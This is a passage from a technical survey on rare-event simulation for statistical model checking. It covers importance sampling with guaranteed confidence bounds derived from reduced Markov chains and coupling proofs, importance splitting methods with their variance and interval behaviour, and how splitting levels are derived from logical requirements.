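The lower end of the interval doesn't need this. The estimate is never negative and its expected value is p, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 times p. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95 percent lower bound on p, however bad the altered model is. *SCARCE* (2026), which describes a method related to importance splitting, proves a bound of this kind. At the 5 percent level, its bound allows the estimate to be 20 times too high, although in one set of tests the estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of a reference value. But a safety requirement usually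 needs an upper bound on p, and the analyst needs b to get one.

### How close the limit must be to p

If every run is worth between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of runs:

P(|estimate − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²/b²)

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of a single run:

P(|estimate − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−Nt²/(2σ² + 2bt/3))

The analyst doesn't have to measure σ², because it is at most bp − p². (The average of (z · L)² can't exceed b times the average of z · L.) The number of runs for a precision of 10 percent at 95 percent confidence then depends only on the ratio of b to p:

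| Upper limit b | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1.125 p (the swapped hazard chain) | 234 | 120 |
| 10 p | 18,400 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 p | 184 million | 762,000 |
| 1 (plain simulation of the hazard count) | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 billion |

The balanced likelihood ratio methods keep every weight below 1, so they belong in the bottom row when used with these inequalities. Their variance may be much lower than that of plain simulation, but a limit of 1 on the weights is too loose to prove it.

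Defensive mixing bounds the weights for any altered model. In each run, the simulator uses the original model throughout with probability a, and otherwise uses the altered one. Each run's probability in the mixture is then at least a times its original probability, so its weight is at most 1/a. This rules out infinite variance, such as that of the hazard chain that rises with probability 0.99.

A guaranteed interval still takes many runs when we mix in the original chain. With a = 0.1, the limit on a run's weight is 10, compared with 1 for plain simulation. When we mix the original hazard chain with the swapped one, every failing run weighs about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the limit is still 10. Even with zero variance, the term 2bt/3 in Bernstein's inequality requires about 25/(ap) runs, or 1.3 billion for the hazard count.

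A better inequality can't avoid this if it uses only the limit on the weights. That limit allows one run in 538 million to have a weight of 10. Such runs would add 10 percent of p to the estimate on average, and ruling them out takes about 1.6 billion runs.

### Taking the limit from a smaller chain

Barbot and colleagues get a limit close to p by solving a smaller chain exactly. The analyst designs a reduced chain with few enough states for a numerical model checker to handle. A map f assigns each state of the full chain to a state of the reduced one, matching failure with failure and the safe end with the safe end. The checker computes H(s), the probability that the reduced chain fails when it starts from f(s).

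The reduced chain must overestimate failure in a particular way. For every state s of the full chain with H(s) > 0, it must satisfy

Σ P(s → s′) · H(s′) ≤ H(s)

where the sum covers all next states s′. In other words, a step of the full chain never raises H on average. Barbot and colleagues call a reduced chain with this property a reduction with guaranteed variance. The true failure probabilities satisfy the inequality with equality.

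The altered chain uses the formula for the zero-variance measure, with H in place of the true failure probability:

Q(s → s′) = P(s → s′) · H(s′)/H(s)

This applies to every next state except the safe end, which gets the remaining probability. The inequality ensures that the other probabilities add up to at most 1, so the remainder is never negative.

Each step of a failing run multiplies the run's weight by P/Q = H(s)/H(s′). As with the zero-variance measure, all the values of H cancel except the first, H(s₀), and the last, which is 1. A failing run therefore counts as exactly b = H(s₀), and a run that ends safely counts as 0.

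Since the average value of a run is p, the altered chain must fail with probability p/b. The number of failures in N runs then has an exact binomial distribution, so the analyst can compute the Clopper–Pearson interval for p/b and multiply both ends by b. A relative error of 10 percent takes 100 × (b/p − 1) runs. Wald's test and the stopping rules for yes-or-no verdicts also become valid again, and they now need few runs because p/b is not small.

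The swapped hazard chain is an example, with a constant weight of 9⁻⁷. Setting H to 9ⁱ⁻⁸ for a count of i and to 0 at the safe end produces this chain. If 89 of 100 runs fail, the guaranteed interval for p is 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.97 × 10⁻⁷.

The inequality also prevents the analyst from overlooking a route to failure. For example, the power surge destroys the hazard machine at the start of nine runs in ten million. If H at the start were still 9⁻⁷, or 2.09 × 10⁻⁷, the surge alone would add 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the left side and break the inequality, so the analyst has to raise H at the start to at least 1.11 × 10⁻⁶. The formula for Q then makes the surge happen in 81 percent of the altered runs.

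### Proving the inequality by coupling

The inequality must hold in every state of the full chain, which has too many states to list. Barbot and colleagues therefore prove it from the structure of the model. They match each event in the full chain with an event of the same probability in the reduced chain. After each matched pair, H at the full chain's new state must not exceed H at the reduced chain's new state. Averaging over the events then gives the inequality, because the average of H over the reduced chain's next states is H(s).

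They use a coupling to compare two values of H without computing them. A coupling runs two copies of a chain side by side, using the same random events for both, while each copy on its own still moves with the correct probabilities. If the first copy has always failed by the time the second one fails, then the first copy's starting state has at least as high a failure probability as the second's.

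The main example is a tandem queue, in which customers are served in a first queue, then in a second, and then leave. Each step is an arrival or a service in one of the two queues, and a service in an empty queue changes nothing. A run starts with one customer and fails if the number of customers in the system reaches some number N before the system is empty.

The reduced chain allows at most R customers in the second queue. When that queue is full, the first queue's server stops, so customers stay longer and the system overflows more often. The map f moves any customers beyond R in the second queue back to the first.

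When R is 4, the map sends (3, 6), the state with three customers in the first queue and six in the second, to (5, 4). If a customer then leaves the second queue, the full chain moves to (3, 5), which the map sends to (4, 4), while the reduced chain moves from (5, 4) to (5, 3). Both (4, 4) and (5, 3) have eight customers, but (5, 3) has one more in the first queue, who still needs two services. It remains to show that (5, 3) leads to failure at least as often as (4, 4).

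Start one copy of the reduced chain at (5, 3) and another at (4, 4), and give them the same events. The first copy always has at least as many customers in total and at least as many in its first queue. An arrival adds one customer to each copy, so it can't change this. For a service in the second queue, there are two cases:

- If the first copy has more customers in total, losing one leaves it with at least as many as the other.
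- If the totals are equal, the second copy has at least as many customers in its second queue. Whenever the first copy loses a customer, the second copy therefore loses one too.

A similar argument applies to a service in the first queue. The first copy therefore overflows no later than the second, which completes the proof for these two states. The same reasoning works for all states and for any N and R.

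### Results

Barbot and colleagues built the method into their statistical model checker COSMOS. For a tandem queue that overflows at 50 customers, with R = 4, the exact probability is 3.8 × 10⁻³¹. From 20,000 runs, COSMOS gave an interval of width 9.6 × 10⁻³³, less than one-sixth as wide as the interval from an earlier importance sampling method with the same number of runs. With heavier traffic and a limit of 5,000 customers, the numerical checker in PRISM had not finished after 12 hours. COSMOS took about 70 minutes, including the time to solve the reduced chain, and gave an estimate of 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ with an interval whose width was about 17 percent of the estimate.

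*Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique* (Barbot, 2014) later extended the example to eleven queues in a row. The full chain has 418 billion states and the reduced one about 38 million. The reduced chain fails with probability 5.70 × 10⁻⁴¹, and 100,000 runs gave a confidence interval of 5.23 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 5.26 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the full chain. More than 90% of the altered runs failed.

Barbot also tried rescaling the altered probabilities instead of sending the remainder to the safe end. Failing runs then have different weights, but none exceeds b, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For the eleven queues, the estimates varied much less, but the Hoeffding interval was 0.055 × 10⁻⁴¹ wide, compared with 0.025 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the exact binomial interval, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance. A version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the measured variance would give a width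 of about 0.007 × 10⁻⁴¹, with the same guarantee.

The other large example models processes as walkers on a line of 15 positions. Each walker starts in the middle and drifts towards position 1, where its job is done, but it can also reach position 15, where the job aborts. Neighbouring walkers sometimes block each other from moving towards 15. The reduced chain removes the blocking, so the walkers become independent and only the number at each position matters. With eleven walkers, this reduces the number of states from 8 × 10¹² to about 4.5 million. COSMOS used 321,000 runs to estimate the probability that a majority of the jobs abort, which came to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁸.

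The guarantee is weaker for the walkers because COSMOS stopped the simulation when the interval's width fell to a tenth of the estimate. The loss of coverage is probably small because the simulation produced many failures, but a stopping rule for yes-or-no verdicts would have avoided it.

If b is far above p, the interval is still valid but takes too many runs to narrow. In one version of the tandem queue, a run fails if the second queue reaches 1,000 customers before it empties. The reduced chain's value was 82 times the estimate of p, so only about one altered run in 82 failed. With 3,000 runs, the interval was as wide as the estimate.

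The method did not work for the bottleneck property that the second queue fills up before the first. The reduced chain treated the second queue as always holding at least R customers, which made failure far too likely. Barbot and colleagues found no reduced chain that worked for this property.

Barbot gives a small example in which merging states removes almost all the benefit of importance sampling. A run enters state 1 with a small probability ε and state 2 otherwise. It then fails with probability 1 − ε from state 1 and ε from state 2, so the overall failure probability p is about 2ε. If the reduced chain merges the two states, the inequality requires the merged state's failure probability to be at least 1 − ε. The limit b is then close to 1, and the method needs about as many runs as plain simulation. A good reduction should merge only states with similar failure probabilities, and the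 analyst has to judge which states are similar without knowing those probabilities.

### What the guarantee rests on

People still work out the reduced chain, the map, the matching of events and the coupling proof by hand, and an error in any of these can invalidate the interval. Barbot and colleagues suggest that theorem provers could check the proofs. Barbot's thesis removes the manual work for one class of systems, in which many processes move through copies of the same sequence of states and wait for one another at certain points. It gives a coupling argument that covers the whole class and an algorithm that constructs the reduced chain.

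Solving the reduced chain can also introduce error. COSMOS originally used PRISM for this step. Ordinary value iteration approaches H from below, and its values before convergence violate the inequality wherever the two chains behave alike, because another iteration would increase them. The altered probabilities then add up to slightly more than 1. The simulator has to rescale them, so a failing run has a value slightly greater than b.

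This does little harm if the solver stops only when no value changes by more than one part in a million, because the excess is then at most 0.1 percent over a run of 1,000 steps. Stopping when the absolute change is below 10⁻⁶ gives no such assurance, because the values that matter may be around 10⁻³⁰. Sound model checkers also compute a converging upper bound, which avoids the problem because any error in it is in the direction the inequality allows.

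COSMOS can still run without a proof of the inequality. It then rescales the altered probabilities wherever they add up to more than 1, and a failing run can have any weight from b upwards. Barbot tried this on the dining philosophers, a standard problem where everyone at a round table needs two forks to eat. The rare event is that they all hold their right fork and wait forever for the left one.

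With 10 philosophers the estimate was four times too low, and with 15 it was 580 times too low. In both cases the reduced chain's failure probability was below the true p, which is impossible when the inequality holds. With 10 philosophers, a single run with a weight of 10⁻⁶ contributed more to the estimate than 5,000 runs with weights around 2 × 10⁻¹² combined.

### Deadlines and continuous time

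With a deadline, the chance of failure depends on how many steps remain, so H must too. Let Hᵥ(s) be the probability that the reduced chain fails within v steps. The inequality becomes

Σ P(s → s′) · Hᵥ₋₁(s′) ≤ Hᵥ(s)

and Barbot proves that it follows from the same coupling, so the analyst doesn't need a second proof. But the simulator now needs one table of values for each number of remaining steps. It computes the tables from v = 0 upwards and uses them in the opposite order, starting from the full deadline.

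*Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, by Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, compares three ways for the simulator to store or recompute its tables. For a deadline of 10,000 steps, the first method stores all 10,000 tables. The second stores about 200 and recomputes the rest in blocks of 100 as the simulator reaches them. The third stores only about 14 but takes longer, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the deadline.

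If events happen at random times, the number of steps before the deadline is random. The standard technique, uniformisation, adds steps that leave the state unchanged, so that steps occur at the same average rate in every state. The number of steps before the deadline then follows a Poisson distribution. The failure probability is the average of the probabilities of failing within n steps, weighted by the Poisson probability of each n.

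The method estimates these probabilities with a separate exact interval for each n in a suitable range. It then takes the weighted sum of the intervals and adds a bound on the part outside the range. The error probabilities also add up. For the tandem queue, about 156 intervals with an error probability of 10^-6 each, and one more for large n with an error probability of 10^-3, give a total of 0.001156.

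The test case was an overflow of 50 customers within 100 time units. For five queues, a model with 345 million states, the simulation agreed with PRISM's exact value of 3.94 × 10⁻¹¹. It was about ten times faster than PRISM and used up to 28 times less memory. For eight queues, a model with 45 trillion states, the simulation took about three days and gave an estimate of 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, with a confidence interval narrower than 3 percent of the estimate. The method that stores every table ran out of memory on this model.

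Barbot's largest application, a chain of reactions that carries a signal into a living cell, had no guarantee. The rare event was that all molecules of the last protein in the chain became fully active within 10 time units. The reduced model had fewer molecules in the earlier stages, but Barbot had no proof of the inequality. In both cases where the exact answer was known, the normal 99 percent interval from a million runs lay entirely below it. In one, the upper end was 5.9 × 10⁻²⁶ and the true value was 8.2 × 10⁻²⁶.

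### Guarantees in more recent work

Cosmos' *Rare Events* lists only waiting queues and a biological case study as applications of the method. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) takes a different approach, bounding a program's failure rate on random inputs by dividing the inputs into regions. If a region's probability is too hard to calculate, the paper estimates it by importance sampling. It splits the permitted error probability between these estimates and the failure rates within the regions.

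*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* requires every such estimate to have an error bound that holds for finite samples and at all times simultaneously, because users tend to add runs until the estimate settles. It notes that the rare-event literature usually provides only a point estimate or an asymptotic interval. The requirement is therefore difficult to meet when the weights have no known bound.

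Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem on the number of runs gives an error bound that holds for finite samples and needs no limit on the weights. But *Beyond exponential tilting* shows that this bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. The bound also depends on the distance D between the ideal and the altered model, so the analyst would need an upper limit on D that doesn't come from the sampled runs.

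## How does importance splitting work, and how far can its interval be trusted?

Importance splitting divides the way to failure into stages, estimates the probability of getting through each one, and multiplies the results. It does not change the model's probabilities. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea in 1951 for neutrons passing through a radiation shield. As Jegourel and colleagues explain, hardly any neutron crosses the whole shield, but one that has reached a certain depth has a fair chance of getting slightly deeper, and every neutron that crosses must pass through each depth in between.

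For other systems, the analyst needs an importance function, a score of how close a run is to failure, and a rising list of levels of that score. Every failing run must pass all of them. Let g₁ be the probability that a run reaches the first level, g₂ the probability that a run at the first level goes on to the second, and so on. Then

p = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ

No factor is smaller than p, and most are far larger, so each takes few runs to estimate.

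The hazard counts from 2 to 8 are natural levels for importance splitting. From a count of i, the probability of reaching i + 1 before 0 is (9ⁱ − 1)/(9ⁱ⁺¹ − 1). This is 0.1 for the first stage, 0.1099 for the second and almost exactly 1/9 for the other five. The product of the seven probabilities is exactly p.

Splitting needs no likelihood ratios, so the simulator can remain a black box, as long as it can save a state and continue from it several times with fresh random numbers. This also makes splitting attractive for models with non-exponential waiting times. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) uses it for these models because importance sampling is much harder to apply to them.

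### Fixed effort

The simplest version runs the same number of simulations, N, in every stage:

1. Start N runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends safely.
2. Record the fraction that reached the level.
3. Save the states in which they reached it, and draw from these at random until there are N starting states again.
4. Repeat for the next level, and multiply the fractions at the end.

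If no run gets through some stage, the estimate is 0. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five runs per stage. Two runs reach the first level, three of the next five reach the second, and two of the last five reach the rare event, so the estimate is 2/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.096.

Each stage estimates an ordinary yes-or-no probability, with a squared relative error of (1 − g)/(gN). If the stages are independent and the errors small, the squared errors add up:

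squared relative error ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1 − g)/g

For the hazard count, the first stage adds 9 to the sum, the second adds 8.1 and each later stage adds about 8, for a total of 57.1. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is √(57.1/1,000), or about 24 percent. Plain simulation would need 94 million runs for the same precision. A relative error of 10 percent takes about 5,700 runs per stage, or 40,000 in total. Plain simulation would need 538 million runs for that, and importance sampling with swapped probabilities would need 13.

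### RESTART

In RESTART, which Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano published in 1991, the number of runs varies. The simulator starts with a single run, and whenever a run rises to a new level, it makes copies that continue independently. Suppose a run splits into nine at each hazard count from 2 to 7. A run that reaches 2 becomes nine runs, and on average one of them reaches 3 and splits into nine again. A copy ends as soon as it falls below the level at which the simulator created it, which saves simulation time. The run that produced the copies can continue below that level, so the sample still includes the descent.

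A failing run has passed six splits, so its weight is 1/9⁶, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Ten starting runs produce one failing run on average. The estimate of p is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the number of starting runs. RESTART suits long-run quantities such as unavailability, whereas fixed effort requires every run to have a clear end.

### Adaptive splitting

Fixed levels are hard to choose in advance. If two neighbouring levels are too far apart, no run may get from one to the other. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds the levels during the simulation:

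1. Simulate N complete runs and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Take the lowest of these scores as the current level, and discard every run that never rose above it.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy keeps the survivor's history up to its first state above the level, and the simulator continues from there with fresh random numbers.
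4. Multiply the estimate by the fraction of runs that survived, and repeat until every run has failed.

If scores vary continuously, each round discards a single run and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. With the ideal importance function, which ranks states by their probability of failing, the squared relative error is then about ln(1/p)/N, according to *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (Cérou, Martel and Rousset, 2022). With 1,000 runs and a p as small as that of the hazard count, the relative error would be 12 percent, half the error with seven stages.

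The hazard count can't have such fine levels, because its scores are whole numbers and most runs tie. About 900 of 1,000 runs never score above 1, so the first round discards them all, and the algorithm reproduces the seven stages. A program that instead discarded one tied run at a time, restarted the copy from the tied level and multiplied the estimate by 0.999 each time would need about 57,000 rounds and would return a wrong estimate of around 10⁻²⁵.

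### Which versions are unbiased

Fixed effort and RESTART give unbiased estimates for any choice of levels and score. For methods that attach weights to copies, Dean and Dupuis give the general rule that the copies' weights must add up, on average, to the weight of the run they came from.

The adaptive version was less well understood at first. Jegourel and colleagues used a form of it that keeps a set share γ₀ of the runs in each round. On average, its estimate is too high by a relative amount of about M₀(1 − γ₀)/(γ₀N), where N is the number of runs and M₀ is the number of full rounds. With 1,000 runs, γ₀ = 0.1 and seven full rounds, this bias is about 6 percent. It is small compared with the random error, and the analyst can correct for it by dividing the estimate by 1 plus the relative bias.

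*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that adaptive splitting is unbiased, however many runs it discards per round, if the simulator can draw replacements from exactly the right distribution. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) removed that condition for Markov chains. The estimate is unbiased for any importance function and any number of runs, provided that the program correctly handles ties and the points at which runs are copied.

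### The interval and its assumption

Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, name the availability of "useful confidence intervals" as an advantage of splitting over importance sampling. The interval they mean comes from the 2013 paper. For an estimate p̂, it runs from

p̂ / (1 + zσ/√N) to p̂ / (1 − zσ/√N), with σ² = Σ (1 − g)/g

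where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence and the estimated fractions stand in for the true level probabilities g. For the hazard count with 1,000 runs per stage, it extends from 0.68 to 1.88 times the estimate. It covers p in about 95 percent of experiments, because the stages really are independent. Every run that reaches a count of 5 is in the same state, so it makes no difference which earlier run it descends from.

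In general, the sum is only a lower limit on σ². Jegourel and colleagues noted this in 2013, explaining that the starting states become less independent from level to level because the algorithm copies successful runs. For simplicity, they assumed that this effect is negligible. They repeated each experiment many times, so their results can be used to test the assumption.

### Three experiments

All three used fixed levels and 1,000 runs per level.

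The first is the chemical network on which the group had already tested importance sampling. The rare event is that the number of D molecules exceeds 460 within 3,000 steps, and the eight levels run from 390 to 460 in steps of ten. The second has 100 dining philosophers and about 10⁹⁵ states. The rare event is that one given philosopher finishes eating and puts down the chopsticks within seven steps, with levels for trying to eat, picking up the first chopstick, picking up the second, eating, and finishing. The third is a repair model with four components of each of three types, and it fails if all twelve are down before the system returns to full working order. The score is the number of broken components. PRISM computed the exact probability of failure, 1.177 × 10⁻⁷.

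The paper reports the average and standard deviation of the repeated estimates. The "formula" row is a calculation from the paper's published level probabilities. The last row is the published standard deviation divided by the average, or by the exact value for the repair model.

| | Chemical network | Philosophers | Repair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Repetitions | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
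| Average estimate | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relative spread, formula | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Relative spread, repeated runs | 1.6 | 1.15 | 0.69 |

The true spread is about two to five times what the formula gives. If the estimates followed a lognormal distribution with the published average and spread, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true value only about half the time for the chemical network and about 70 percent of the time for the repair model. For the philosophers model, the formula gives no upper end because 1 − 1.96 × 0.64 is negative. Getting one would take at least 1,562 runs per level.

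The later paper on distributed splitting shows the same discrepancy in its model of a leader election protocol, which has a failure probability near 10⁻⁶ and six levels of roughly equal probability. With 1,000 runs per level, the formula gives a relative spread of about 0.23, but the spread across 100 estimates was about 0.77.

Even so, splitting greatly reduced the work. One estimate for the chemical network takes 8,000 partial runs, while plain simulation would need about 49 million complete runs to match its actual spread.

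Jegourel and colleagues also ran the adaptive algorithm 1,000 times on the chemical network and got 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 70 percent above the fixed-level result. They attributed the difference to chance, since 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ lies inside the fixed-level interval of 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. But that interval describes a single estimate, and the average of 1,000 fixed-level estimates has a standard error of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the adaptive estimates were extremely scattered. A bias of 6 or 7 percent is also far too small to explain the difference. The score counts whole molecules, so runs can tie, and the handling of ties may have contributed. The fixed-level runs may also have missed a few rare, very large estimates.

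### Why the formula falls short

Uneven levels can't explain the gap, because the formula already includes their effect. In the chemical network, the level probabilities fall from 0.30 to 0.02, and the last level contributes 47 of the total of 118. Eight equal levels would reduce the total to 74 and the relative spread from 0.34 to 0.27.

The formula does not account for how much runs at the same level can differ. Two runs with 430 molecules of D may differ in how many molecules of C remain to turn into D. Two philosophers with one chopstick each may have different numbers of steps left. In the repair model, a single repair restores all broken components of type 1 or type 2, but only one component of type 3, so it matters which components are broken.

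If only a few runs reach a level in a promising position, their descendants make up most of the runs in all the later stages. An experiment's later fractions are then all high or all low, depending on whether it happened to include such runs. The published figures for the chemical network confirm this. If the levels were independent, the average of the final estimates, 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, would equal the product of the average fractions, but that product is a third lower, at 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The standard deviation of the fraction at the first level is 0.012, as the binomial distribution predicts for 1,000 independent runs. At the last level it is 0.009, twice the binomial value.

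Cérou and colleagues give the correct variance for fixed levels and large N. It is the formula's sum plus, for each level except the last, a term proportional to the variance of the failure probability among the states in which runs enter that level. These extra terms are zero for the hazard count. They are also zero for the thermostat if the score is the distance from the set point, because 5 degrees too hot and 5 degrees too cold are equally dangerous. Splitting therefore covers both of the thermostat's routes to failure, whereas importance sampling with one multiplier per command found only one.

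Shared ancestors don't invalidate the interval when the extra terms are zero. In the hazard count, the roughly 111 failures at the end of an experiment descend from only about 26 of the 1,000 original runs, and the interval is still correct.

### What "asymptotic" promises

The interval is asymptotic. For a fixed system and set of levels, its coverage at best approaches 95 percent as N grows, and the theory doesn't establish how large N must be. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) proves such a result for adaptive splitting in the related problem of a random vector whose score exceeds a high threshold. As N grows, the adaptive version becomes as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels.

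None of this shows what happens when N stays fixed as failure becomes rarer, the usual situation in practice. Cérou and colleagues let N go to infinity first in their analysis of rare events and call the fixed-N case an open problem.

### Repeating the whole algorithm

A simple remedy is to run the entire algorithm many times with fresh random numbers and compute the standard error from the spread of the estimates. Because the runs are independent, this spread reflects any dependence within each run. The average of the estimates is unbiased because each estimate is.

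The number of repetitions has to be based on the true spread of the estimates. On the chemical network, a relative error of 10 percent takes about 250 repetitions, or 2 million partial runs, whereas the formula gives only 95,000 partial runs. An estimate that is never negative and has a standard deviation larger than its mean usually falls below that mean, so a handful of repetitions will probably give an average that is too low and a standard error that is too small.

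Some methods estimate the variance from a single experiment. *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries* (2021) does this by counting how many failures descend from each starting run, because shared paths make a variance formula hard to derive. This works when the families of different starting runs evolve independently, as in RESTART. In fixed effort and adaptive splitting, the families share a fixed number of places, so they affect one another. Lee and Whiteley proposed an estimator for that case based on the ancestry of the final runs, and *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) proves that it converges to the right value for adaptive methods too. The estimator becomes unreliable if nearly all the final runs descend from a few ancestors.

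Repetition also makes it easy to use several processors, because each machine can run its own complete experiment and the results can then be averaged. A single splitting experiment is harder to divide, because the program must collect the results of each stage before starting the next. The adaptive version is the hardest to divide, since it stores complete runs and discards only a few per round, which leaves little to do in parallel. The 2015 paper therefore gives a fixed-level algorithm in which a central server fetches from the other machines only the states it needs to replace unsuccessful runs.

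The authors compared this alternative with the adaptive algorithm on three models with failure probabilities near 10⁻⁶, using 100 estimates of each kind:

| | Adaptive, one thread | Fixed levels, one thread | Average of five fixed-level experiments in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 7.3 s | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ in 2.5 s | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ in 5.8 s |
| 150 philosophers | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ in 5.4 s | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ in 1.7 s | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in 3.7 s |
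| Ten dependent counters | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in 15 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in 2.8 s | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ in 4.8 s |

The figures are the standard deviation of the estimates and the time each one took. Five crude experiments run in parallel were about as precise as one carefully adapted experiment, or better, and took less time. The work can be divided only so finely, because an experiment returns 0 if any stage has no successful run. With only 20 runs per stage, this would happen in about half of all experiments on the hazard count.

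### When the score points the wrong way

A poor importance function doesn't make splitting biased, but it can make it useless. Large deviations theory describes how.

In methods that make a set number of copies at each level, the number of runs can grow exponentially. Dean and Dupuis proved that it stays manageable only if, between any two states, the method multiplies a run by at most one over the probability of getting from the first to the second, up to factors that don't matter on an exponential scale. For the hazard count, this means at most nine copies per level. With 20 copies, the expected number of runs grows by a factor of 2.2 at each count, which is tolerable for a machine that fails at a count of 8 but produces more than 10¹³ runs for one that fails at 40. With three copies, the number of runs shrinks instead, and the squared relative error per starting run triples with each additional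 count.

If the score also counted harmless warning lights, and these came on often enough, the number of runs would explode however few copies the method made. Fixed effort would prevent this, but most of its runs would have many lights on and few hazards.

*A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) showed that the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event. Even then, the method often falls short of the best possible efficiency. For adaptive splitting, Cérou and colleagues require more specifically that the state in which runs are most likely to enter a level lie on a most likely path to failure. This condition holds if each level has one state that is both the easiest to reach from the start and the easiest to fail from, but it can also hold otherwise.

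Checking such conditions requires some knowledge of how the system fails. When a large deviations analysis of the system is available, *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* uses it alone to construct a splitting scheme that achieves the best efficiency, whereas importance sampling needs further corrections. Dean and Dupuis add that splitting has a less dangerous worst case, because a run's weight never exceeds 1.

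Without such knowledge, analysts can run the algorithm with several importance functions and compare the results. Bréhier and colleagues recommend this because the estimate is unbiased for any of the functions. In some of their experiments, the confidence intervals for different functions didn't overlap until they had used enough repetitions. Researchers call this "apparent bias". Most runs give too low an estimate, and rare runs with very high estimates bring the average up to the true value.

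Agreement between scores is weaker evidence, because all of them may miss the same route. With 1,000 runs per stage, fixed effort almost always misses the hazard machine's rare power surge, as importance sampling did, and returns about 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ instead of the true 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, with an interval that ends near 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The formula gives a relative error of 24 percent, but the true relative error is about 2,900 percent, barely below that of 1,000 plain runs. No choice of score can fix this, because a surge leads from the start to failure in a single step, with no intermediate state to copy.

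## How can a tool work out the splitting levels by itself?

The ideal score for importance splitting ranks states by h(s), their probability of failing, which is unknown in advance. Unlike importance sampling, splitting needs only the order of the states, not the ratios between their values of h. For example, the hazard count is an ideal score even though h grows about ninefold with each extra hazard. A rough substitute for h can therefore work well, and a tool can derive one from the requirement or the model.

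### Levels from the requirement

Jegourel and colleagues showed in 2013 how to get levels from the logical formula by looking for a chain of conditions, each stricter than the last, that ends with the requirement. Every failing run then meets all of them, as splitting requires.

If the formula joins several conditions with "and", the chain adds them one at a time. The analyst can choose the order, ideally so that each new condition is about equally hard to meet. The order also affects when a run scores. If the chain starts with "the pump has failed" and continues with "and the alarm has failed", a run in which the alarm fails first scores nothing until the pump fails.

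Many failures also have a natural counter, such as a number of molecules or broken components. Logical rules can turn the levels of a counter into levels for a larger formula. If "twelve components are down" implies "eleven components are down", then "eventually twelve are down" implies "eventually eleven are down", and the same holds for "always", "next" and "until". Jegourel and colleagues used the "until" rule to get the eleven levels of their repair model, from two broken components to twelve. The levels were not equally hard to pass, with 73 percent of runs passing the first and only 2.3 percent passing the last.

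A tool can also take levels from time limits. A condition that holds for 420 steps also holds for the first 350, so a run scores higher the longer it keeps the condition. In the leader election protocol, where the rare event is that no leader emerges within 420 steps, Jegourel and colleagues placed levels at 70, 140, 210 and so on. Nested requirements work similarly. If a core fails by overheating for ten steps in a row, starting within the first 100 steps, the levels can be one overheated step, two in a row, and so on up to ten.

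The same trick fails for "eventually" properties. "A collision within 60 steps" is not a useful level on the way to "a collision within 50 steps", even though the second implies the first. A run that collides at step 55 has passed the 60-step level but can never pass the 50-step one, so copying it is useless. Jegourel and colleagues warn about this because a score must not fall as a run gets longer.

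Time still matters for such requirements. Suppose the hazard machine must fail within a fixed number of steps. A count of 5 with two steps left can't reach 8, while a count of 3 with five steps left still has a one in 100,000 chance, so ranking by count alone puts these states in the wrong order. Jegourel and colleagues therefore suggest adding a heuristic that gives higher scores to shorter runs. For 150 dining philosophers, such a score gave 109 levels, compared with five from the logic alone.

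### Observers that track the formula

A copied run has to continue from the same point in the formula as well as in the model, so the saved state must include the formula's counters. If the original had overheated for six steps in a row, its copies need only four more.

For some formulas, these take up a lot of memory. For example, a formula might require that, at some step, either an alarm sounds or the temperature stays high for the next 1,000 steps. Until the checker can determine whether the temperature stays high, it has to store whether the alarm sounded at each of up to 1,000 steps. Copying all this could take as long as simulating.

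In their 2015 paper, Jegourel and colleagues restrict the logic to formulas that need only a few counters, whatever the time limits. They compile each formula into observers, small programs that run alongside the simulation. Each handles one operator, such as "always for k steps", and outputs "true", "false" or "undecided" after every step. The observers for inner operators feed the outer ones, and the simulation stops once the outermost observer outputs "true" or "false".

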